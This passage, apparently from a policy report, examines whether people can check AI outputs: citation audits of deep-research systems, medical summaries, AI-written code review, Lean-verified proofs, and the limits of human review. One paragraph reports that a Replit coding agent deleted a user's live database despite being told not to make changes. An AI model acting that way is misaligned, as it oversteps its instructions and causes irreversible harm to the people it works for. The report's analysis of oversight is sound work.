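*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) scores a model's justifications on how well they help people tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Better scores required outside information suited to the subject, as one would expect if a model's own reasoning, however clear, adds no independent evidence.

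But people don't always verify the answers they could verify, as the invented citations show, so a good explanation may raise d without changing c. Fok and Weld's "only" may also be too strong. In a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues, people who received short descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail caught more of its errors in all three domains tested. Such a description can't confirm any single answer. Fok and Weld could fairly reply that it works by telling people where to verify, but it is a different aid from the one they had in mind, and a developer could supply it even when answers are hard to explain.

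### What raises detection

General warnings have little effect. In a randomised trial with medical students, a notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no difference to how often they took its diagnostic advice. In another study, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's trust in it, but specific false statements still influenced them. Marking the doubtful parts of an answer works better. Spatharioti and colleagues (2025) had people research cars with an AI search tool that sometimes gave wrong details, and colour-coding the details by confidence helped them notice the errors.

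Another approach makes people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs that, for example, asked for the person's own decision before showing the AI's. People followed wrong suggestions less often than they did with ordinary explanations, although they liked the most effective designs least. The order seems to matter for experts too. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians who saw the AI's recommendation first deferred to it more than those who had already formed a judgement. A hospital could have physicians form their own judgement first without changing the model, but this would take up some of the time the software was supposed to save.

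Detection can also rise because people reject more of everything. Bo and colleagues (2025) tested three interventions on 400 people: a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some conditions, but they generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad. Yazan and colleagues also found that participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of both its wrong and its right answers. The formula for residual risk counts only the errors that get through, so residual risk would be zero for a doctor who ignored the software entirely.

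People who know more about AI may avoid this problem. In the same experiment, people who knew terms such as "hallucination" and "token" well (one standard deviation above average) had about 50% higher odds of being right when the chatbot was wrong, and did no significantly worse when it was right. They didn't check more often, so they were probably better at judging what they found. This is a correlation, and people who know such terms may differ in other ways. The physicians in Pakistan all had 20 hours of training and still followed flawed advice, but there was no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat.

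Working habits also matter. For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), Liu, Zhou, Shen and colleagues planted false information in a chatbot's answers and logged how 77 people used them to take a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. People who passed on little of the false information tended to read the task closely and look for particular details. Those who passed on a lot often skipped that reading and copied whole paragraphs, and some hesitated over a false statement but used it anyway.

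Practice on planted errors could counter the low-prevalence effect. In the breast-screening study, participants missed 30% of cancers when cancers were rare, but only 12% of the same cancers when they were common. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback on every miss helped volunteers stay alert once targets became rare again. Airport screening software already inserts images of fictional weapons into the X-rays of real bags. A clinic could similarly plant errors in its AI system's recommendations, provided it made sure that none reached a patient.

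## What happens to checking as outputs grow longer and combine more sources?

Most experiments on checking use short outputs, such as a diagnosis, a rating or the answer to one question, but many AI systems now produce much longer ones. Deep-research systems write cited reports from dozens of web searches, and other systems summarise a patient's records or rewrite large parts of a program. Longer outputs take more time to check because they contain more claims. Combining sources adds a different difficulty, because a reader can confirm every claim and still not know whether the conclusion is right.

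### A report with 200 claims

Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks an AI system whether patients should switch from one blood thinner to a newer one. The system writes a report with 200 factual claims, each with a 2% chance of being wrong. The report will contain four errors on average. If errors occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%.

Checking all 200 claims at three minutes each would take ten hours. The pharmacist has one hour, so she checks 20 claims at random. If exactly four of the 200 are wrong, the chance that she skips all four is 180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × 177/197, or about 65%, which leaves a 35% chance that she checks at least one. If her detection rate (d) is 60%, the chance that she catches at least one is only 22%. Finding no errors in that hour is therefore weak evidence that the report is sound.

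With a fixed amount of time, the checking rate (c) falls as the report gets longer. If she has T minutes and each of the report's n claims takes t minutes to check, then c = T ÷ (n × t), up to 100%. The table shows what she can achieve in one hour if she catches every error in the claims she checks.

| Claims in the report | Checking rate (c) | Expected errors | Expected errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
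| 20 | 100% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 200 | 10% | 4 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 19.6 |

She removes 0.4 errors on average in the hour she spends checking each of these reports. She has time to check only twenty claims, so each additional claim adds errors at the full rate. She could catch more errors if the reports gave confidence levels, like those in Ahuja's document tasks, to help her choose which claims to check.

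### When a check costs more than the work

If the pharmacist could have written the report herself in eight hours, a ten-hour check would take more time than the AI saved. Users in her position save time only if they check just part of the output. To finish in four hours, half the time she would have spent writing, she could check at most 80 claims (c = 40%). A rule that assumes a full check would therefore assume that these users spend longer on the report with the tool than without it.

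The same thing can happen with short documents. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised pilot trial in which 17 doctors at Kyoto University Hospital wrote discharge summaries and referral letters for six simulated eye patients. Doctors who edited AI drafts finished the summaries about a minute faster than those who started from a template, but took about 53 seconds longer on the referral letters, which the template group wrote in roughly three minutes. Neither difference was statistically significant. The edited drafts were better than the template group's documents on most measures, and the unedited drafts had the lowest quality. The review was therefore worth doing, but a doctor who had adopted the tool to save time would have had a reason to skip it.

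Three minutes per claim is an assumption, and actual times vary widely. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, researchers spent 10 to 60 minutes per review evaluating and fact-checking chatbots' answers to background questions. Most of the chatbots gave no citations, which probably slowed the work.

### Why combining sources is a separate problem

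A list of 200 phone numbers is long, but anybody can check any entry, and a wrong number affects only the people who dial it. "The newer drug is safer", drawn from forty trials, is one short sentence, but no single trial can confirm it. A reader with enough time could check the whole phone list but might still be unable to check the claim about the drug, because the evidence that would correct it may not be in the report.

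A synthesised conclusion can also depend on many claims. If the pharmacist's conclusion requires 20 claims to all be correct, and each is 98% reliable, there is a 33% chance that at least one is wrong.

Early errors can spread, too. Suppose the system misreads the dose in one trial, then uses that figure to compare the two drugs and estimate the hospital's costs. Each later step may follow correctly from the one before, so a pharmacist who checks the cost estimate will find nothing wrong with the arithmetic. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors of this kind through three open-source deep-research systems. In these systems, some AI agents search for pages and summarise them, others write notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. In one case, a searching agent invented a claim and the later agents passed it on accurately.

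Hirsch and colleagues sampled sentences from each agent and counted both unsupported claims and faulty citations as mistakes. Agents that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in about 1–15% of sentences, while an agent that summarised all the documents from a search made them in 62%. Some of the differences between agents may come from the models they ran on. But in one system, MS-Agent, the smallest model made mistakes in 0.9% of sentences when summarising single pages, while a larger model that wrote chapters from other agents' notes made them in 62%. Model size can't explain that gap, so combining material probably causes many of the mistakes. The figures are approximate because an AI judge counted the mistakes, and it agreed with human labels on only 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

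A report can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. Suppose three small trials favoured the newer blood thinner, and a fourth, larger than the other three together, found no difference. A report that gave each trial one accurate sentence would make the evidence look like three against one. A report that left out the large trial would be worse, because it would contain nothing about that trial for the pharmacist to check. To find the omission, she would have to repeat the search she had asked the AI to do.

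One-sided selection seems to be common. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested AI search and deep-research systems on 168 debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. They called an answer one-sided unless it included statements both for and against. Between 55% and 95% of the deep-research answers were one-sided, depending on the system. GPT-5's deep-research mode sometimes argued opposite sides of the same debate depending on how the question was worded. A reader could check every citation in a one-sided answer and find them all accurate.

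### How often citations support their claims

Citations are the main aid these systems offer readers who want to check an output. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation. The invented court cases fail the first test. In recent audits, most links work, and the failures are sources that don't support the claims they are cited for.

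*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), the starting point for these audits, tested four AI search engines with 1,450 questions. Thirty-four people compared the answers with the cited pages. The pages fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Answers that seemed more useful tended to have less accurate citations, perhaps because engines that copied closely from their sources cited them accurately but included irrelevant material. That pattern is weak evidence because the study covered only four engines.

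Medical answers did little better. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used an AI pipeline called SourceCheckup to split the answers of seven language models into statements and compare each one with its sources. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reports that in an earlier version the AI judge agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another. Across 800 questions, 50–90% of answers were not fully supported, depending on the model. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half the answers contained at least one such statement. Unless its answers averaged only about two statements, the unsupported statements must have clustered in some of them. Such clustering helps a reader a little, because one bad citation is then a reason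 to distrust the rest of the answer.

Deep-research reports are much longer. In the DeepTRACE audit of August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues ran 303 questions through nine search and deep-research systems and used an AI model to compare each statement with the sources. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the deep-research systems. GPT-5's deep-research mode did best, at 79%. Its reports averaged about 142 statements and 200 citations, which implies that about 40 citations in a typical report did not support their statements. Checking all 200 at three minutes each would take a reader ten hours. The AI model's verdicts agreed only moderately with human ones, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

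*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with web search on 130 research questions. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim in only 39–77% of cases. More searching lowered this share. When the limit on tool calls, such as searches, rose from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the links remained as good as before.

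Part of this decline may come from Onweller and colleagues judging each citation separately. A sentence that combined facts from two pages could fail both checks, even if the pages together supported it. But a reader who opens only one of the links can't confirm the sentence either.

| Audit | Systems | Judge | Share with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 4 AI search engines | People | 51.5% of sentences; 74.5% of citations |
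| Wu and colleagues | 7 models, medical questions | AI | 10–50% of whole answers |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Deep-research systems | AI | 40–80% of citations |
| Onweller and colleagues | 11 commercial models with search | AI | 39–77% of cited claims |
| Hirsch and colleagues | 3 open-source deep-research systems | AI | 7–59% of sentences that needed a citation |

These results don't show a clear general improvement since 2023. The best systems have probably improved, but several recent ones score no better than the search engines of 2023. The comparison is rough because the audits used different questions, definitions and judges. The audits also don't include the strongest models now available, so current rates may be higher.

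A longer output can contain more unsupported statements even if they make up a smaller share of it. At the 2023 average, a ten-sentence answer had about five sentences that lacked full support. GPT-5's deep-research mode left 12.5% of relevant statements without support, but that is about 15 statements in a report of typical length. Unsupported statements may still be true, and the audits did not measure how many were false. The reader can't tell which are true without checking other sources.

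### Summaries of medical records

Doctors can compare an AI summary of a patient's record with the record itself, so they should be able to catch omissions as well as false statements. Park, Sather and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, tested a GPT-4o tool that summarised records from other hospitals and cited the file and page for its information. In a trial on 62 patients, clinicians rated the citations highly in 85% of summaries but gave 45% a low rating for thoroughness. They reported errors in 25 summaries, and 13 errors could have affected treatment. One summary named the wrong breast, and another didn't mention that a marker left after a biopsy had moved. Among problems with scans, missing information (13 cases) was more common than wrong information (4).

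The tool did not clearly save time. The eight clinicians who answered the final survey were neutral on average, and one described proofreading as an extra step. Half of them used the tool before reading the record. A clinician who starts with the summary must then go through the record to find what the summary left out.

*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) also reports more omissions than inventions. In comments on 147 summaries, ten doctors reported missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information five times. One summary left out a patient's kidney transplant assessment, although it appeared in a note the tool had summarised. Kahl and colleagues point out that missing information is harder to detect, so the doctors may have overlooked more omissions than inventions. The tool was a 2023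 version of GPT-4 that could take in only short stretches of text, which caused some of the omissions. In a newer Dutch evaluation, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, only 6.8% of AI summaries scored low on completeness.

People also leave things out. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied, in an audit of 50 AI drafts. Five of the six doctors who edited the draft with the invention deleted it, and the least experienced kept it. When the same doctors wrote notes by hand for the six cases with omissions, 21 of their 36 notes lacked the item that the AI had left out, so many of the omissions were probably unimportant. Similarly, in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians found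 11 inaccuracies in AI-written summaries and 12 in those by their colleagues.

These comparisons support using AI summaries more strongly than they support relying on readers to correct them. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, editors had ten minutes to read the record and three to edit a draft. The AI drafts needed less editing than the physicians' drafts, but senior doctors found more invented details in the edited AI versions. Most of these were not severe, and the time limits may have let more of them through, though hospital doctors often work under time limits too.

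### Large code changes

At most software companies, a colleague reviews a change to a program before it goes into use. Reviewers struggled with large changes long before AI. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) summarises earlier research, which found that the size and spread of a change affect how well reviewers detect defects. Large changes also tend to get less useful comments, according to *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026). *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that changes that mix unrelated tasks are a particular problem because the extra code can hide the part that matters.

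AI has increased both the number and the size of code changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 changes at a software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of changes to AI, and each reviewer had about twice as many to handle as before. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment, so the amount of careful checking stayed the same while the output grew.

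AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance, even after He and colleagues adjusted for size. The median AI-written change had 66 lines, compared with 41 for other changes.

Yet the share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise. This is the best evidence in these studies that human checking can fall sharply without much visible harm. Automated review grew from 19% to 84% of changes over the same period and may have caught some of the errors. The AI may also have made fewer errors, or human reviews may never have caught many. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they caution that counting reversals misses some defects and slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

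Developers themselves are less reassured. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Among those who compared their work before and after AI, 60% said that changes were too large more often than before, and 13% said less often. Reviews fell short of the thoroughness they wanted more often for 47% and less often for 19%. Subtly wrong code was more common for 40% and less common for 26%. One developer described an AI fix that solved the reported problem but introduced a fault in how people viewed their mail, which the team noticed only after accepting the change. Neither study planted defects, so the share that reviewers miss is still unknown.

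Code has an advantage over a written report because a reviewer can run it. The pharmacist has no comparable test for a report on blood thinners. In a survey for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked their activities from 1 (most time) to 8 (least time). Running the code ranked higher on average for AI-written changes (4.9) than for human-written ones (6.0). A good test can reveal a fault anywhere in a long program without anyone reading every line. Formal proofs can be even longer and remain checkable, because a computer can verify every step.

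### Do links, summaries and structure solve the problem?

Developers could reply that better design makes long outputs checkable again. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes that deep-research systems link every key claim to specific evidence, show contradictions between sources, and keep the effort of checking low. This would help a good deal with length. If a link to the exact passage cut the time per claim from three minutes to 30 seconds, the pharmacist could check 120 of the 200 claims in her hour. Her chance of checking at least one of the four errors would rise from 35% to about 98%, although an average of 1.6 errors would be among the claims she skipped.

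Developers can also make the links more accurate. Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to a deep-research system called AI-Q. In one, they instructed the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and in the other, they gave it extracts from the original pages instead of other agents' notes. Each raised the share of sentences with proper support by about five percentage points, to roughly 70%, without making the reports worse in other respects.

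Faster or more accurate links don't show readers what a report leaves out. The breast-cancer summaries lacked important findings even though their citations were highly rated. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) used two scores to test a small research system for personal devices. When the system could read more of each source, the share of cited claims with support rose from 45% to 58%. The second score, which also counted how much of the relevant evidence the system cited, stayed near 22% because the system's searches had missed most of that evidence.

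A short summary at the top of the report saves reading time but adds another step of synthesis. In AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 85% of the errors in the final reports, although it made fewer errors per sentence than the agents that wrote its notes. A reader who checks only the summary also relies on the system to have chosen the right points.

A fixed structure deals with omissions better than the other replies do. If a summary always has a line for allergies, an empty line prompts the doctor to look. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a tool that works through a fixed list of questions about patients with heart failure and links key details to the original notes. In a pilot study, doctors who used its summaries often reviewed charts faster without losing accuracy. This suggests that experts can still check a synthesised output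 when they know in advance what it should contain.

But the list covers only what its designers anticipated. After early tests, Park and colleagues changed their tool to always state the type of marker left after a biopsy, but in the later trial, one of the serious errors was a summary that didn't mention that a marker had moved. A report on a new research question is even harder to check for omissions, because nobody has a complete list of what it should include. An expert who knows the main trials may notice that one is missing, but a generalist probably won't. Another AI system may help find gaps, but it could miss the same trial.

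### When a reviewable tool stops being reviewable

If a tool recommends an antibiotic and shows the guideline passage behind it, a doctor with 15 minutes can easily compare the patient with the passage. Later versions might also use the hospital's data on resistant bacteria, a dozen recent trials and a summary of the patient's whole record. If the maker still displays every source, the tool could appear to meet Criterion 4 as well as before.

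The user's time limits how much of a long output they can check. At three minutes a claim, the doctor can check five claims. If the recommendation depends on ten claims, c falls to 50%, and if it depends on 200, c falls to 2.5%. Only claims that could change the recommendation need to count. The doctor could still review a 200-claim output if five claims determined the recommendation and the doctor could identify them. But if the tool chooses those five, the doctor is relying on it for the step most likely to mislead.

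The limit for synthesis comes earlier. A guideline is a synthesis of many studies, but a named committee wrote it and other experts have had a chance to criticise it, so a doctor checking the first version of the tool only has to judge whether the guideline fits the patient. Once the tool weighs the trials itself, nobody has done the committee's work for that recommendation. The doctor can't rule out a missing or underrated trial without repeating the search, and then the review takes about as much work as the original task. The tool was reviewable when it applied one guideline, but most users can no longer review it once it replaces the guideline.

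A strict version of this limit would exclude some software that the FDA now exempts, such as the program that ranks cancer drugs from a database of studies. The FDA could fairly reply that this program shows the full study reports and that an oncologist may know the literature well enough to notice a gap. That reply is good for a specialist in a field with a few well-known trials, but much weaker for a generalist or for a field with hundreds of studies.

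Criterion 4 sets no limit on the number of claims or sources. The FDA recognises the problem with length when it warns about information overload, but showing information more selectively doesn't help a doctor find evidence that the tool never processed. Because makers of exempt software file nothing with the agency, an update could turn the antibiotic tool from one that applies a guideline into one that writes its own, and the FDA might not find out.

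## Which risks remain after an output has been checked?

A doctor may be unable to check an AI system's synthesis of forty trials, but a computer can check a mathematical proof of any length if the author writes it in a formal language such as Lean. A formal proof consists of steps so small that a program can test each one against fixed rules of logic, and Lean rejects the whole proof if any step fails. Mathematicians therefore don't have to trust the author, even if the author is an AI system that is often wrong.

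In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that one of its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture. The conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, concerns how sharply waves can focus and implies that extreme focusing is brief. By 2019, mathematicians had proved only the two-dimensional case. Yang (2026), writing for the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that OpenAI obtained the proof on October 18 and finished a Lean version the next day.

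Fermat's Last Theorem took even longer to prove, more than 350 years. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, reviewers took about two months to find a critical gap, and Wiles took about a year to repair it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a team of Claude agents has since written a simplified version of the proof in 13 million lines of Lean, in 11 days. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate effort to formalise the theorem, compiled the code himself and ran the standard checking tool on it. He didn't have to read the 13 million lines, and the checking rate (c) and detection rate (d) in the formula for residual risk are both close to 100% here, however long the proof is.

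### Why checking can be easier than finding

Most people would have to try many candidates to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but they can check the answer 83 × 97 with one multiplication. Computer scientists call the set of problems that a computer can solve quickly P, and the set whose solutions it can check quickly NP. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody knows whether every problem in NP is also in P, which is called the P versus NP question.

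Formal proofs have the same structure. A computer can quickly check whether a proof is valid, but the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. If P equalled NP and the method were practical, finding a proof of reasonable length would be nearly as routine as checking one. In the same October release, OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which held that a central NP problem requires exponential time. The gap between finding and checking may therefore be narrower than most researchers had assumed. The disproof doesn't settle whether P equals NP, because a method can be faster than exponential and still be far too slow for P.

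When a proof is hard to write but easy for a program to check, a regulator can tolerate an unreliable AI system, because the checker discards the bad proofs before anybody uses them. Few of the outputs that regulators worry about are this easy to check. For example, no program can test whether a drug is right for a patient by applying the rules of logic.

### A perfect check of the wrong statement

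Lean checks a proof against a formal statement that somebody has to write, but it can't check that the statement matches what people meant. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof for one of the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. In Nguyễn's forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Thomas Bloom, who works on the website that collects these problems, confirmed that the proof was correct. He added that Erdős had posed two versions of the problem and that Aristotle had solved the easier one. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version and written the easier one by mistake.

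Something similar happened about five weeks later. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the problem's wording on the website was vague, so it was unclear whether Aristotle's first proof solved the intended version. Two days later, Aristotle produced another proof that settled the question.

Somebody therefore has to read the formal statement, which can take far less work than reading the proof. For Fermat's Last Theorem, people wrote only a one-line statement of the goal, and a program confirmed that it matched the statement in Mathlib, the main community library for Lean. But people don't always check the statements promptly. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the 372 results OpenAI released on October 6 had a complete Lean proof, and that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Quanta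 Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share with formal proofs closer to a third.

A formal proof may also cover less than the paper published with it. In December 2026, OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that every space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere has the sphere's smooth structure. As GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains, Lean accepted a proof that one counterexample exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples, which the Lean proof doesn't cover.

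A written argument may be wrong even when its conclusion is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to translate this proof into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who heard only that Lean had accepted the proof might have trusted the faulty version.

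Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For example, one estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it doesn't show that the written argument is sound, and Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether it is. In another case, according to *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), Aristotle repaired a mistake in ChatGPT's written draft while formalising it, and the researchers noticed only after the formal proof was finished.

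In these cases, Lean can confirm the conclusion without confirming the explanation that people will read and reuse. Criterion 4 has the opposite problem, because a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation and still not learn whether the recommendation is correct.

### Code that passes its tests

Most software has no formal proof, so developers rely on tests, which check the program's behaviour only on chosen examples and can miss a lot. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes from three projects. They accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had adopted. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automated tests.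 Many of the objections concerned style, but some changes broke other code or didn't fix the problem at all. The AI systems dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work, so current systems would probably do better.

Formal methods catch more errors than tests do, but they only check a program against its specification, the precise description of what the program should do. Symbolic Software (2026) reported an error in a formal specification of ML-KEM, a standard method for exchanging encryption keys. Since its first version, the specification had described a different function from the one in the official standard. A developer who completed every proof would have proved that the program matched the wrong definition.

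In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes had an AI agent run a formally verified compression program more than 105 million times on test inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found two bugs that the proofs didn't cover. One was in a part of the program that nobody had verified, and the other was in the underlying software that every Lean program uses.

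A seeded-error test can miss harm caused by a wrong specification, because the researchers who plant the errors also decide what counts as an error. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 outputs are harmful, 30 because they break the specification and 10 because the specification is wrong. A perfect check against the specification catches the 30 and lets the other 10 through, yet the maker can truthfully report a detection rate of 100%.

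### Outputs that are harmful because they work

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software, for example to gain access to a computer. Its user can easily verify it by running it. If verifiability alone set the risk tier, a system that writes exploits would belong in a low-risk tier.

The formula for residual risk clearly gives the wrong result when the user is an attacker, because it assumes that harm comes from errors. An attacker does harm with the correct outputs, and verification helps the attacker find them without the expertise to judge the system's work. If each attempt has a 5% chance of working, an attacker who can test 50 independent attempts has about a 92% chance of finding at least one that works, compared with 5% for an attacker who has to pick one without testing.

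Defenders benefit from easy verification too. In November 2026, OpenAI described an automated system that found, validated and wrote patches for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Validation spares defenders from investigating false alarms. Whether defenders or attackers gain more depends on who has access to such systems and how quickly people install the patches. Attackers and defenders can check the output equally well, so a regulator would have to assess those factors directly, along with how much the system could help an attacker.

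### When somebody else bears the harm

The recruiter with 400 applications can check a program's scores against the applications, but a wrong score mostly harms the applicant. Self-interested users check only when the loss they expect to avoid for themselves (p × d × L) exceeds the cost of checking. Suppose 4% of scores are wrong (p), a careful reading catches 60% of those (d), and each reading costs the employer $10. The loss (L) from a wrongful rejection might be $5,000 for the applicant but $50 for the employer, which has plenty of other candidates. Each reading is then worth an average of $120 to the applicant but only $1.20 to the employer, so an employer that considers only its own costs will skip it.

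The employer may also never learn that it made a mistake. A lender learns that it approved a bad loan when the borrower stops paying, but nothing reveals the error when it refuses somebody who would have repaid. Lenders and recruiters therefore get little practice at noticing wrongful rejections, even if they check conscientiously.

Some harms to other people appear only across many decisions. If a program scored women two points lower than equally qualified men, many women would lose interviews over thousands of applications. A recruiter who checked applications one at a time probably wouldn't find the pattern, because no single score would look wrong, but an auditor could find it by comparing groups.

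Liability can bring the user's interests closer to those of the person harmed. Penalties for invented citations give lawyers a reason to check citations on their clients' behalf, but Charlotin's database shows that this is not always enough. Laws such as the GDPR also let some people contest automated decisions about them, although an applicant who never sees the score will find it hard to contest.

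### Actions that come before the review

The formula counts a check only if it happens before the harm. It is reasonable to assume this timing for software that gives advice and then waits, but an AI agent, which carries out tasks by itself, may send a message or delete a file before anyone checks it.

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of a project run by the software investor Jason Lemkin, although he had told it not to make changes. Lemkin could easily verify that the database was gone. The damage was limited because the deletion turned out to be reversible, and he later restored the data.

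Late checks are less useful when an agent works quickly. If an agent takes 200 actions an hour and a person reviews its work once an hour, a mistake goes unnoticed for 30 minutes on average. In that time the agent takes another 100 actions, some of which may build on the mistake. Monitoring can shorten the delay, and OpenAI describes using several layers of it so that staff can intervene before incidents escalate. But monitoring limits harm that has already begun, and it can't recover a payment that the recipient has already withdrawn.

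Developers can restore the earlier kind of check by requiring the user's approval before the agent acts. An agent that drafts an email and waits for approval gives its user the same chance to check its output as advisory software does. If the agent needed approval for all 200 actions, though, the user would soon approve most of them without reading. A better design would require approval only for actions that are hard to undo. A regulator judging such a design would need to know which actions the agent can take without approval and how many of them are reversible. The FDA's proposed grid covers part of this, because one of its axes ranks functions by how independently they act.

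### One error, many users

A user's check protects one decision at a time. Suppose 1,000 clinics each use a different source of advice, and each source has a 1% chance of being wrong about a certain drug. About ten clinics will get bad advice. If all 1,000 use the same model, and it also has a 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 99% chance that no clinic gets bad advice and a 1% chance that they all do. The average is the same, but the second situation is more dangerous if hospitals can cope with ten clinics' mistakes and not with a thousand at once.

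A shared error can be easier to discover. If each clinic had an independent 30% chance of noticing it, at least one almost certainly would, and the maker could then correct it for everyone. This depends on the clinic reporting the error and the maker acting on the report.

Lean's developers quickly fixed one shared flaw. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 that made a bogus short proof of the theorem appear checked. The developers merged the first fix about three hours after the report and the rest within five days. The bug wasn't in the kernel, the core program that checks proofs, and anyone who asked Lean to list the proof's assumptions would have seen a suspicious extra one. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes a separate bug that did affect the kernel, but not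 the recommended procedure for checking proofs from untrusted authors.

It is also generous to assume that users notice errors independently of one another. Users who consult the same websites may all find the same widespread mistake there, as participants did in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. AI reviewers can also miss the same errors. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes several separate AI reviews that all missed gaps in a mathematical argument. An AI system found the gaps only when it had to write the argument in Lean.

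### Skills that fade

People who rely on a system may gradually become worse at the work they need to check. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that could become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% in the three months before the system was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

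The study was observational, and loss of skill is only one possible explanation. The centres performed many more colonoscopies after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been more tired, and the patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, although they might lose the habit of looking as carefully. The study measured how well doctors worked without AI, which is related to but different from how well they would catch the AI's mistakes.

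If detection rates also fell by about a fifth, users who checked every output and at first caught 60% of errors would later catch 48%. Out of 40 errors, they would miss about 21 instead of 16. A regulator who measured detection only when the product went on sale would not see this change.

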